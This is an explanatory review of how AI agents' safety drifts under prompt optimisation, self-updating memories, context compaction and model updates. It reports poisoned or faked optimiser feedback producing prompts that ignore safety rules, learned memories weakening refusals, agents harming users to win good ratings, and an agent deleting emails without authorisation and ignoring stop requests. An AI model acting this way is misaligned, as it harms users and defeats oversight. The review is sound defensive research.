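A study of code security gives a weak hint in the other direction. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a coding agent's whole harness, including its prompt. When the search rewarded only working code, the share of programs that withstood a test attack fell on unfamiliar types of task, from 46.7% to 43.3% on one benchmark and from 46.4% to 39.3% on another. With about 30 tasks per test, these drops amount to one task and two tasks, which is too few to support the paper's conclusion that agents optimised for a single objective sacrifice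 the other. On the tasks used for the search, security rose slightly on both benchmarks.

*Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) measured the safety of prompts that four older optimisers had tuned for accuracy alone. The prompts ran on GPT-3.5, and a judge checked the replies to 150 harmful requests. Safety scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 for a sentiment task and from 0.30 to 0.63 for a spelling task. The paper doesn't report safety scores for the initial prompts, so the low scores may not be due to optimisation.

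There are two reasons to suspect that optimising a prompt can weaken refusals. First, optimisers sometimes write instructions that push the model to answer, such as the false claim that truth-telling puzzles always have definite solutions. If such an instruction works like Gupta and Tanwisuth's answer-first prompts, it could make the model less ready to refuse. Second, training on harmless material can weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports this effect in two small models whose weights were adjusted using school mathematics problems, though adjusting weights is only an analogy for editing a prompt.

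An experiment could settle the question as follows:

1. Choose several harmless tasks and write an initial prompt for each. Keep harmful requests out of the training and validation cases, and score only the task.
2. Run GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad many times on each task, because runs of the same optimiser can produce very different prompts.
3. As a control, have the same language model rewrite the initial prompts equally often without seeing any scores. This separates the effect of pursuing a score from the effect of rewriting.
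4. Give every prompt the same harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. Include some that suit the product, such as the faked photo, along with requests for private data and questions that tempt the model to lie.
5. Have graders who do not know which prompt produced a reply count new violations and repairs, and calculate discriminability and the criterion.

If only the criterion for refusing has risen, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, and a sentence asking for more caution might restore the old balance. If discriminability has fallen, asking for more caution could restore the old refusal rate for harmful requests only by making the model refuse more harmless ones.

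### Corrupted feedback

Much stronger evidence exists for deliberately bad feedback. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, used TextGrad to optimise a one-line prompt telling GPT-4.1 to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4.1 also wrote the new versions. In most experiments, all the training requests came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help. Zhao and colleagues then used 300 other HarmBench requests to measure the attack success rate, the share that received a harmful reply. They report the worst prompt from 50 rounds, since a developer might stop at any round:

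| Training requests | Score that the optimiser received | Attack success, initial prompt | Attack success, worst later prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful | Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Harmful, containing fake feedback | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| The same, with a defence | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% |
| Mostly harmless, some containing fake feedback | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% |

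Harmful requests alone did not make prompts less safe when the score measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimiser added safety instructions unprompted, and even the least safe of the 50 prompts was slightly safer than the original. But when Zhao and colleagues secretly replaced the helpfulness score with a harmfulness score, attack success rose by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. A different optimiser, Trace, produced nearly the same increase. One of the resulting prompts included an instruction to ignore safety protocols.

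Attackers can succeed without controlling the real score. In another experiment, they could only submit requests, but they disguised part of the text as feedback. The optimiser processed this text as a genuine rating, and attack success rose by 0.23. A simple defence, clearly marking where each user's text begins and ends, cut that increase to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness score.

The correctness result matters even to developers who expect no attack, because nobody had tampered with that score and a team could easily choose it in good faith. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their helpfulness score already reflected safety to some extent, while correctness did not. However, every training request in that experiment was harmful, which would be very unusual for a shop. The experiment with mostly harmless requests also included fake feedback, so we cannot tell from it what honest feedback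 would have done.

These effects may differ in size in other products. GPT-4.1 is an old model, its initial prompt contained no safety rules, and the worst of 50 prompts is usually worse than the one a developer would release. But the same weakness could plausibly arise in practice. If the shop feeds customer ratings to its optimiser, customers control both the messages and the scores. If enough of them gave top marks to every refund, deserved or not, they could corrupt the feedback without any technical skill. Zhao and colleagues propose using several independent scores and investigating when they diverge.

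### Scoring safety together with performance

Sinha and colleagues built an early optimiser, SoS, that scores both. It has a language model write variants of a simple prompt and then improves them in alternating phases. In one phase, a model studies errors on the task and suggests corrections until the task score stops rising. In the other, it does the same for cases in which the assistant helped with something malicious. SoS then combines pairs of promising prompts and ranks the results by

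$$w\,A(p) + (1-w)\,S(p)$$

where *A* is accuracy on the task, *S* is the safety score and *w* is the weight that the developer gives to accuracy.

The trade-off between accuracy and safety depended on the task. On the spelling task, the top five prompts ranged from 61% accuracy with a safety score of 93% to 69% accuracy with a safety score of 79%. When the search weighted only accuracy, it chose a prompt that was 71% accurate but safe only 44% of the time. On the sentiment task, the same search found a prompt with 93% accuracy and perfect safety at every weighting.

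The safety score measured only responses to harmful requests, so unnecessary refusals could not lower it. One SoS prompt for classifying sentiment told the model to accept only inputs about "positive and constructive topics". Taken literally, this would exclude many of the negative reviews the classifier is supposed to label.

*A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (early 2025) found that most methods still focused on task performance. Several newer systems also optimise for safety. *MAGE*, for example, keeps prompts that no other prompt beats on accuracy, length and safety together.

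*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) uses a safety score that gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, so unnecessary refusals lower the score. Whether a request is harmful can depend on the user. For example, an assistant should buy a bottle of tequila for most adults, but not for someone who says they have hepatitis. The paper's optimiser rewrites a whole harness to raise accuracy and safety while using fewer tokens. Averaged over 12 models, it reached a safety score of 0.781, compared with 0.747 for TextGrad, 0.669 for GEPA and 0.641 for MIPROv2.

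MoMHa was about 12 points less accurate than a search for accuracy alone at finding names in text and answering multiple-choice questions, but it was more accurate on most other tasks. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute the losses to the penalty for using tokens, so optimising for safety may have reduced accuracy only slightly. When they removed the safety instructions from the search, the safety score fell to 0.716 and accuracy on ordinary tasks barely changed.

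They also report that MoMHa's safety score was 21 points higher than that of the accuracy-only search. This gap isn't evidence that optimising for accuracy weakens safety, because on the safety tasks the accuracy-only method used a standard harness that no search had optimised.

Even a score that counts both kinds of error can hide a shift in the criterion. In the invented example above, the balanced score would rise from 0.81 with the old prompt to 0.84 with prompt A, although A is hardly better at telling requests apart, so developers need to see the two refusal rates separately. MoMHa's harness improved both rates compared with asking the model to reason step by step, partly because it checked the user's circumstances before deciding how to respond.

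Yu and colleagues replace the weighted sum, in which gains can offset losses, with a rule that judges each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from the best scores found so far, *A*\* and *S*\*:

$$g(p) = \max\big(w\,[A^* - A(p)],\; (1-w)\,[S^* - S(p)]\big)$$

Suppose the best scores for accuracy and safety are both 90%, and each has a weight of one half. A candidate with 90% accuracy and 60% safety has the same weighted sum as one with 75% on each. The shortfall rule ranks the balanced candidate higher because its largest weighted shortfall is 7.5 points, compared with 15 for the other.

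The complete method improved working code and security together. On the unfamiliar tasks where searching for working code alone had slightly reduced security, security rose from 46.7% to 66.7% on one benchmark and from 46.4% to 57.1% on the other. The shortfall rule does not explain the whole gain. On its own, it produced fewer programs that were both working and secure than a weighted sum did (63% compared with 70%), and the full result also depended on choosing different tools and checks for each task. A fixed minimum for security worked less well, adding only 3.3 points, because it did not reward further improvement in security once a candidate had met it.

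A larger test, on 357 programming tasks from a third benchmark, showed a modest trade-off. Replacing a standard harness with the new one raised security from 73.9% to 89.4% but lowered the share of working programs from 91.9% to 89.9%.

Safety gains can also disappear on new kinds of cases. One competing method, which combined working code and security in a single score, raised security by 20 points on the tasks used for its search but not at all on new kinds of task. Yu and colleagues' method kept about half of its gain. Adding harmful requests to the refund assistant's training cases would therefore not be enough to show that it had become safer. The shop would also need to test it on kinds of harmful request absent from those cases.

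## What happens when agents rewrite their own instructions after release?

An optimiser that runs before release produces a finished prompt, which developers can test before customers use it. Many agents, however, keep collecting instructions after release. The text that reaches the model then changes from week to week, or even within one conversation, although the stored prompt file stays the same.

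Suppose the shop lets its refund assistant keep notes. The assistant's effective instructions could then change in four ways:

- It saves a memory, such as "this customer prefers store credit", and the harness adds the memory to later requests.
- It draws a lesson from past cases, such as "refund damaged goods at once", and the harness retrieves the lesson when a similar case comes in.
- It writes a skill file, which holds reusable instructions or code for a recurring job.
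- A conversation outgrows the model's input limit, and the harness replaces it with a summary that a model has written. This is compaction, and the summary may omit something the user asked for.

Let *M*ₜ be the notes after *t* updates, and *M*ₜ(*x*) the part that the harness retrieves for input *x*. The output now comes from

$$y \sim P_c(\cdot \mid p, M_t(x), x)$$

so the share of cases in which the assistant meets a rule, *R*ₜ, can change with every update. A test before release estimates only *R*₀. If the assistant keeps separate notes for each customer, the shop eventually has as many versions of the instructions as it has customers, and it has tested one.

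Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw on 683 papers about such systems in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, and point out that success on one task is evidence that a lesson is useful but does not authorise the agent to apply it more widely. "Skip the receipt check" may be sensible for a $15 late delivery but expensive when the harness retrieves it for a $900 laptop. They also found little research on repair. Deleting a bad note may not be enough, because the agent may have written other notes that build on it.

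### Memories that weaken refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether learned strategies affect refusals. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into written strategies, with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on the software repairs in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified for three rounds. It then received requests for harmful code from another benchmark, RedCode-Gen:

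| Agent's input | Requests refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Learned strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Learned strategies, marked "for reference only" | 66.9% | 13.1% |

Refusals fell by 45 points, although the model's weights never changed and repairing software is harmless work. In another quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. A simple remedy, a sentence telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, restored a little over a quarter of the lost refusals (last row).

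This was one agent with one model, and the strategies also made the input longer, which might weaken refusals by itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models and controlled for length. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Agents carried out harmless tasks on simulated websites or in a simulated household.
2. A program called Agent Workflow Memory condensed the records into reusable procedures and then stopped updating them.
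3. The agents received harmful requests. At each step, the harness retrieved the three most relevant procedures.
4. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had done what the harmful request asked.

These are the attack success rates, in per cent, before and after the agents gained experience:

| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
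| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 points. With a second memory system, which kept updating during use, attack success rose early and never returned to its starting level.

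To control for input length, Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experience with an equal length of padding in the system instructions. The attack success rate against GPT-4o on BrowserART was 37% originally, 51% with experience from the continuously updated memory and 38% with padding. Padding changed the BrowserART result by at most 3 percentage points for all five models in this comparison, so the effect came from the content of the experience rather than its length.

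The researchers think the increase occurred because the records describe how to get a job done, and harmless jobs give an agent no reason to record when it should stop. Their reading of individual cases mostly supports this. But some of the increase occurred because the agents became more competent. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the agent had already tried to do the task but failed for a technical reason, and the experience mainly helped it format its plan correctly.

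Research on prompt optimisers leaves open whether learning from harmless tasks with honest feedback can weaken refusals. This result is the closest evidence. Such learning did weaken refusals here, but the agents were learning procedures and no optimiser was rewriting their stored prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding experience from 50 harmful tasks. When those records showed the agent refusing, attack success rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. When the records showed it complying, attack success kept rising. In the first case, the agent seems to have become more inclined to refuse in general, with no clear improvement in telling harmful tasks from harmless ones.

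### Learning to please a rating

An agent can learn from customer ratings to act against the customer or the company. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each case contained a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new query.

In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had earned good feedback in the past but harmed someone's interests. They never did this without the histories. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested breathing deeply. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Marking the memories as references lowered the average to 51.4%.

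Since the researchers wrote the histories by hand, these figures measure how readily models follow a misleading memory, not how often one forms. A simulation gives some idea of how one might form. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service, saving its experience as it went, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

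Ten queries are too few for a precise measurement, but the timing matters for testing because a developer who had repeated the release test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The hypothetical refund assistant would face the same risk if it saved each customer's rating with the decision.

### Rewriting the whole file

Some agents keep their lessons in one file and have a model rewrite all of it after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this method on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. After 60 steps, the file had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without notes.

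When an agent rewrites its instruction file, it can shorten the file and lose information, a failure called context collapse. The evidence here is a single case, but other agents can fail for the same reason. Each rewrite starts from the previous version, so whatever the model leaves out is gone unless the agent learns it again.

The paper's own method, ACE, makes small edits to a list of notes:

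1. The agent attempts a task and marks which notes helped or misled it.
2. A model in the role of Reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons.
3. A model in the role of Curator turns the lessons into short entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it seemed helpful or harmful.
4. Ordinary code adds the entries to the file and removes near-duplicates.

When ACE edits its notes file incrementally, no model rewrites the old notes, so they cannot lose detail through paraphrase. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the average score was 53.3 without notes, 56.9 when ACE rewrote the whole file and 70.3 when it made incremental edits. Most of ACE's gain therefore came from editing the file incrementally.

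The method still depends on good feedback. Updating the notes during a test of labelling financial terms raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the Reflector was given the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% without them. A refund assistant rarely receives feedback on whether its decision was right, so its situation is closer to the case without correct answers.

Updating notes incrementally also does not protect text that a model derives from them. In a *SpecForge* (2026) experiment, ACE updated its notes incrementally, but a model then rewrote every description of a program's parts from the updated notes. One rewrite broke two descriptions that had been fully correct, and the overall score fell from 0.670 to 0.604. The next two steps went mostly into regaining the lost score.

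### Is it better to keep the original records?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, argue that the problem starts earlier, when a model turns experience into general lessons. They had GPT-5.4 write notes from 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without notes, giving it the correct solutions. After the model had updated its notes repeatedly, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. When it wrote the notes from all the puzzles at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

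A model can't improve on puzzles chosen because it solved them once, so a larger test is fairer. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without notes and 38.5% with notes that had been through ten passes of updating.

To find the cause, the researchers restricted what each update could do:

| How the agent updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
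| Add notes only, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records, write no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper identifies rewriting as the most damaging step. Its figures suggest that the influence of old notes on new ones was about as harmful, because hiding the old notes raised accuracy by 20 points when updates could only add new ones. ACE prevents rewriting, but its Curator still works with an existing list.

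Stronger models show the same pattern. When a coding agent managed its own notes over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, keeping part of its gain. Keeping every original record is not a permanent solution either, because the records grow without limit.

ACE's results also vary greatly from run to run. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ACE write three sets of notes for each of eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback. In one combination, the agent scored 78.4 without notes and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three sets, which differed only because of chance and the order of the training tasks. The worst set, from another combination, lowered the agent's score by 69.6 points.

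The agent's own ratings of its notes did not reveal the damage. Under one note, the agent had to give a concrete answer whenever it finished a task. The Reflector marked this note as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. But many of the tasks required no answer, and the agent gave one on 69.0% of those tasks when its input included rules like this, compared with 37.5% without them. The Reflector could detect that the agent had followed the note, but had no run of the same task without the note for comparison.

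Pham and colleagues supply that comparison with an experiment on practice tasks. They group related notes into eight blocks and include each block in each task with probability one half. If *zⱼ* is 1 when block *j* is present and *y* is the agent's success, the block's effect is

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid z_j = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid z_j = 0\,]$$

One method keeps only the blocks of an agent's notes that have a positive estimated effect. It then compares the reduced notes, the full notes and no notes on new practice tasks, and uses whichever scores best. Average success across two memory systems was 66.9 with this method, 55.5 with the full notes and 54.1 with no notes.

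This is a sound way to discard notes that lower the score, but like prompt optimisation, it does not protect requirements that the score does not measure.

### Compaction and the deleted emails

Saved notes can change an agent's behaviour over weeks, while compaction can change it in the middle of a task. After compaction, the harness typically starts afresh with the stored prompt and a summary of the conversation. The refund assistant would therefore keep the four rules in its stored prompt, but it would lose any instruction given during the conversation that the summary left out.

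In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, reported that an agent had lost one of her instructions. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she writes that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction. It began deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

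The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to her. It fits the way compaction works. However, her screenshots show her telling the agent to stop several times while it carried on, and the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain why these new messages had no effect.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in a controlled experiment. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the instruction not to act without approval. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" told the agent to go on without authorising any deletion. There were 100 sessions:

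| Stage | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 |
| After compaction | 30 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 |

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75, which supports Yue's explanation of how the deletions could have begun. Repeating the instruction helped but did not restore the original behaviour. One reason may be that a summary can change the task as well as drop the instruction. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional email.

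### How often compaction loses a rule

Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions of 15 kinds into conversations and agent records of about 100,000 tokens. Summaries of these texts kept 17% of the instructions on average. With longer inputs, GPT-5.4 mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the material and the summarising prompt. Marking instructions as important raised the share that one model kept from 24% to 38%.

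Results were much better in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 sessions. One judge found 81% of them in the next summary, and a different judge found 75.5%.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Many of the inputs that Wang and colleagues used were separate conversations on similar topics joined end to end, with the instruction at the very start, and open-weight models wrote most of the summaries. The 81% also includes descriptions of the software that the user wanted, which summaries rarely lost:

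| What the user specified | Lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An instruction to wait for approval concerns how the agent works, so the last two rows are a better guide to Yue's case than the overall figure. An agent can often recover a lost feature request from the files it has already written, but it has no such record of what it was supposed to leave alone.

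Agents compact their context repeatedly during longer tasks. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Across the models, the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

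After ten compactions, 36% of the rules survived, whereas about 3% would have survived if every compaction had removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first. The average probably combines results from a model that usually keeps the rules and one that loses nearly all of them at once, so developers would do better to measure the model they use than to rely on a general rate.

How early the harness compacted the conversation made little difference to any model's score on these tasks, so the scores would not have revealed the problem. The lost rules also did not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

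Wang and colleagues got the best results by storing constraints separately from the summary. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any constraint into a list, which the harness attaches after the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, agents followed the constraints about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries and 93% to 96% with the list. The method covers only what users write, so it would miss a constraint that the agent had read in a document. The list is also still text in the model's input, which the model may not follow, so an approval that must never be skipped needs a check in the code that deletes the email or pays the refund.

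## What happens to a fixed prompt when the model changes?

An agent that edits its own notes changes the text a model receives, but the model can also change while the text stays the same. In the notation used for *R*, the prompt *p* is fixed while the snapshot *m* changes, and this can change compliance with every rule at once.

The refund assistant could get a new model in several ways. Its code may use an alias, a model name without a fixed version, which the provider may point at a newer version. The shop may have pinned the assistant to a dated snapshot that the provider then retires. Or the shop may choose to upgrade because a newer model is better or cheaper. If the shop chooses to upgrade, it can compare both models for as long as it likes. If a snapshot is being retired, the shop has to compare them before the retirement date. An alias may switch before anyone has compared the models.

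*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the problem widely known by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Providers have since published rules for retiring models, so developers at least know roughly when to expect a change.

### How long a snapshot lasts

The rules of OpenAI date from November 2026, those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* from December 2026, and those of Google Cloud from May 2026:

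| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to undated names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, sometimes only two weeks for previews | GPT-5's undated name shuts down with its snapshot |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5's undated name retires with its snapshot |
| Google Cloud | Google announces the date once the next stable version is out | Auto-updated aliases move to the newest stable version |

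Recent snapshots have lasted little more than a year. GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot shuts down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Requests to a retired model fail, so a shop that does nothing loses its assistant unless its code uses an alias that the provider updates to point to a newer model.

Developers may get less notice of a model's shutdown than they expect. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months, although in its policy it promises six months' notice for generally available models. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice". Anthropic had guaranteed access to Claude Haiku 4.5, the model Han and Kim used in their experiments, only until 15 October 2026. That date has passed, so Anthropic can now retire the model with 60 days'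 notice.

A model's retirement date also depends on the platform a developer uses to access it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they operate. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer reports that one Google platform listed a retirement date for the model while another listed none.

An undated model name may stop working or start pointing to a different model. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asks whether `gpt-5-mini` will keep working after its dated snapshot is shut down, and whether switching to the undated name would be a safe migration. It would not, because OpenAI now lists both names for shutdown on the same day. On Google Cloud, the risk is that the model behind the name changes. The documentation lists `gemini-2.5-pro` both as a model's own ID and as an alias for the newest stable version, so a developer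 cannot tell from the name alone whether the version is fixed.

People who build custom GPTs, which are stored prompts that run inside ChatGPT, get even less time. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from custom GPTs on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can keep using the model through the API until April 2027.

The recommended replacement for a model can also change. OpenAI once recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5 and now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, so a team that began testing early may have tested the wrong successor. The harness may also need changes. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, and code that still sends it gets an error. In such cases a migration changes several parts of the configuration *c*, so a difference in behaviour may not come from the model.

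### Requirements that the prompt never states

Suppose the shop's current model always answers in the customer's language, so nobody has noticed that the stored prompt doesn't ask for this. The next model may answer a Spanish complaint in English. It would still follow all four rules, but Spanish-speaking customers would get worse service.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often model updates break such unstated requirements:

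1. They chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each, they compiled 20 requirements from published prompts, a model's suggestions and an analysis of errors, with human annotators helping to select the important ones.
2. They wrote 20 prompts per task. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared in ten prompts and was missing from the other ten.
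3. They ran every prompt on 100 test inputs, using three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B.
4. A script or a judge checked the outputs against all 20 requirements, whether or not the prompt had stated them. The judges agreed with a human on 95.6% of the verdicts in a check.

The rotation is important because it compares each requirement when stated with the same requirement when unstated. Without it, the unstated requirements might simply have been harder.

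Compliance fell in 22.9% of cases, where a case is one requirement in one prompt across one update. It fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt did not ask for these things, outputs from the August version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support than outputs from the May 2024 version. A developer who called the model by its undated name could have received this update without choosing it.

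The first figure probably includes some noise. Yang and colleagues did not rerun an unchanged model as a control, and a rate based on 100 outputs can easily move by a few points through chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a drop of more than 20 points. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, 4.3% of unstated requirements and 2.3% of stated ones regressed, which is a similar ratio.

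These rates may not hold for 2026 models, since all six versions in the main experiment date from 2024. Yang and colleagues report that their findings also hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but testing one version of a model cannot show the effect of an update.

However, the explanation for the difference does not depend on the model generation. The old and new models receive the same instruction when a prompt states a requirement, but when the prompt omits it, compliance depends entirely on the defaults each model learned in training. A provider can change those defaults for reasons unrelated to the product, and newer models' greater skill at following instructions does not help when the prompt lacks the relevant instruction.

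When a model meets a requirement that the prompt leaves out, the omission can go unnoticed until an update changes the model's behaviour. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models were best at meeting format requirements and worst at conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather when it might affect their plans.

Conditional requirements are also hard to discover by reading outputs. Let *a* be the share of inputs to which a requirement applies, *b* the share of those on which the model breaks it, and *c* the chance that the reader notices. To find at least one violation with probability *s*, the reader needs about

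$$n = \frac{\ln(1-s)}{\ln(1-abc)}$$

outputs. If 5% of the shop's customers write in Spanish, the new model answers half of them in English, and the reader never misses it, a 95% chance of discovery takes 119 replies. A developer who skims 20 replies after an update will probably find nothing.

### Why developers cannot simply state everything

Models also follow requirements less reliably when the prompt contains many of them. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. Some requirements plainly conflict, such as explaining code to beginners and describing all its dependencies. But Llama's compliance with a requirement to mention transport options fell by 64 percentage points without any obvious conflict.

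Yang and colleagues therefore tried an optimiser that chooses which requirements to state. It tests combinations of requirements on one model, searching for the combination that gives the highest average compliance with the whole list, including the requirements left out of the prompt. Compliance rose by 3.8 points on average, and the prompts became 41% to 45% shorter.

The optimiser tends to drop requirements that the current model already meets by default. This is efficient for now but makes the prompt depend on those defaults. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best selection of requirements depends on the model, and recommend keeping a stable list of all requirements outside the prompt. Developers can then check the full list whenever the model changes and choose again which requirements to state. For the refund assistant, the list should include "reply in the customer's language"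 even though the current model does this without the instruction.

### One company's migrations

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how two forced model changes affected a commercial product. Their company, Tursio, sells a search tool that turns plain-English questions into database queries. Each question triggers 33 model calls on average. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and had a year's notice of that model's shutdown. It moved to a preview of GPT-4.5. OpenAI then retired that preview with three months' notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

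The prompts had passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k. Unchanged, they passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on the GPT-4.5 preview. Those figures look harmless, but the failures blocked the company's automatic release process. They were also varied:

- Both new models invented column names that did not exist in the database.
- Both misread a column called TIMES_LATE, a count of late payments, as a time.
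- GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step for questions about "the last three months".
- GPT-4.5 sometimes replied with a message such as "could not find", which the parser could not read.

Many of GPT-4.1's failures fit the explanation about defaults. GPT-4 had worked out what a vague question implied, while GPT-4.1 did so only when instructed. OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows instructions more closely and infers unstated rules less readily. Tripathi and colleagues print simplified versions of Tursio's old and new prompts for extracting filters. The old prompt had three short instructions and some examples. The new one prescribes an exact output format and adds eight rules, including one to infer implicit columns, which the old model had done without being told.

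With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio now follows a fixed procedure for each migration:

1. Run 110 test questions on the new model and collect the failures. The questions come from customers' real workloads and range from easy to hard.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind those failures.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide for the new model when rewriting.
4. Rerun the questions and keep rewriting until all of them pass.
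5. Run the product's regression tests. If any fail, extend the set of questions and start again.

The first migration took a couple of months. The procedure cut this to a couple of weeks, though part of the saving may have come from the team already knowing what tended to break. A couple of weeks fits comfortably within Anthropic's 60-day notice period, whereas a couple of months could use it all up. Even the shorter migration leaves little room when a provider withdraws a preview model at two weeks' notice.

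The perfect scores before and after the move are weaker evidence than they seem. Tursio had adjusted the old prompts until they passed on GPT-4-32k, so any other model was likely to do slightly worse on those tests. It then rewrote the prompts until they passed on GPT-4.1. Without a held-out set, nobody can tell how the new prompts handle questions Tursio didn't use in the rewriting. Tripathi and colleagues also don't give the number of regression tests, so 98% could mean one failure or hundreds.

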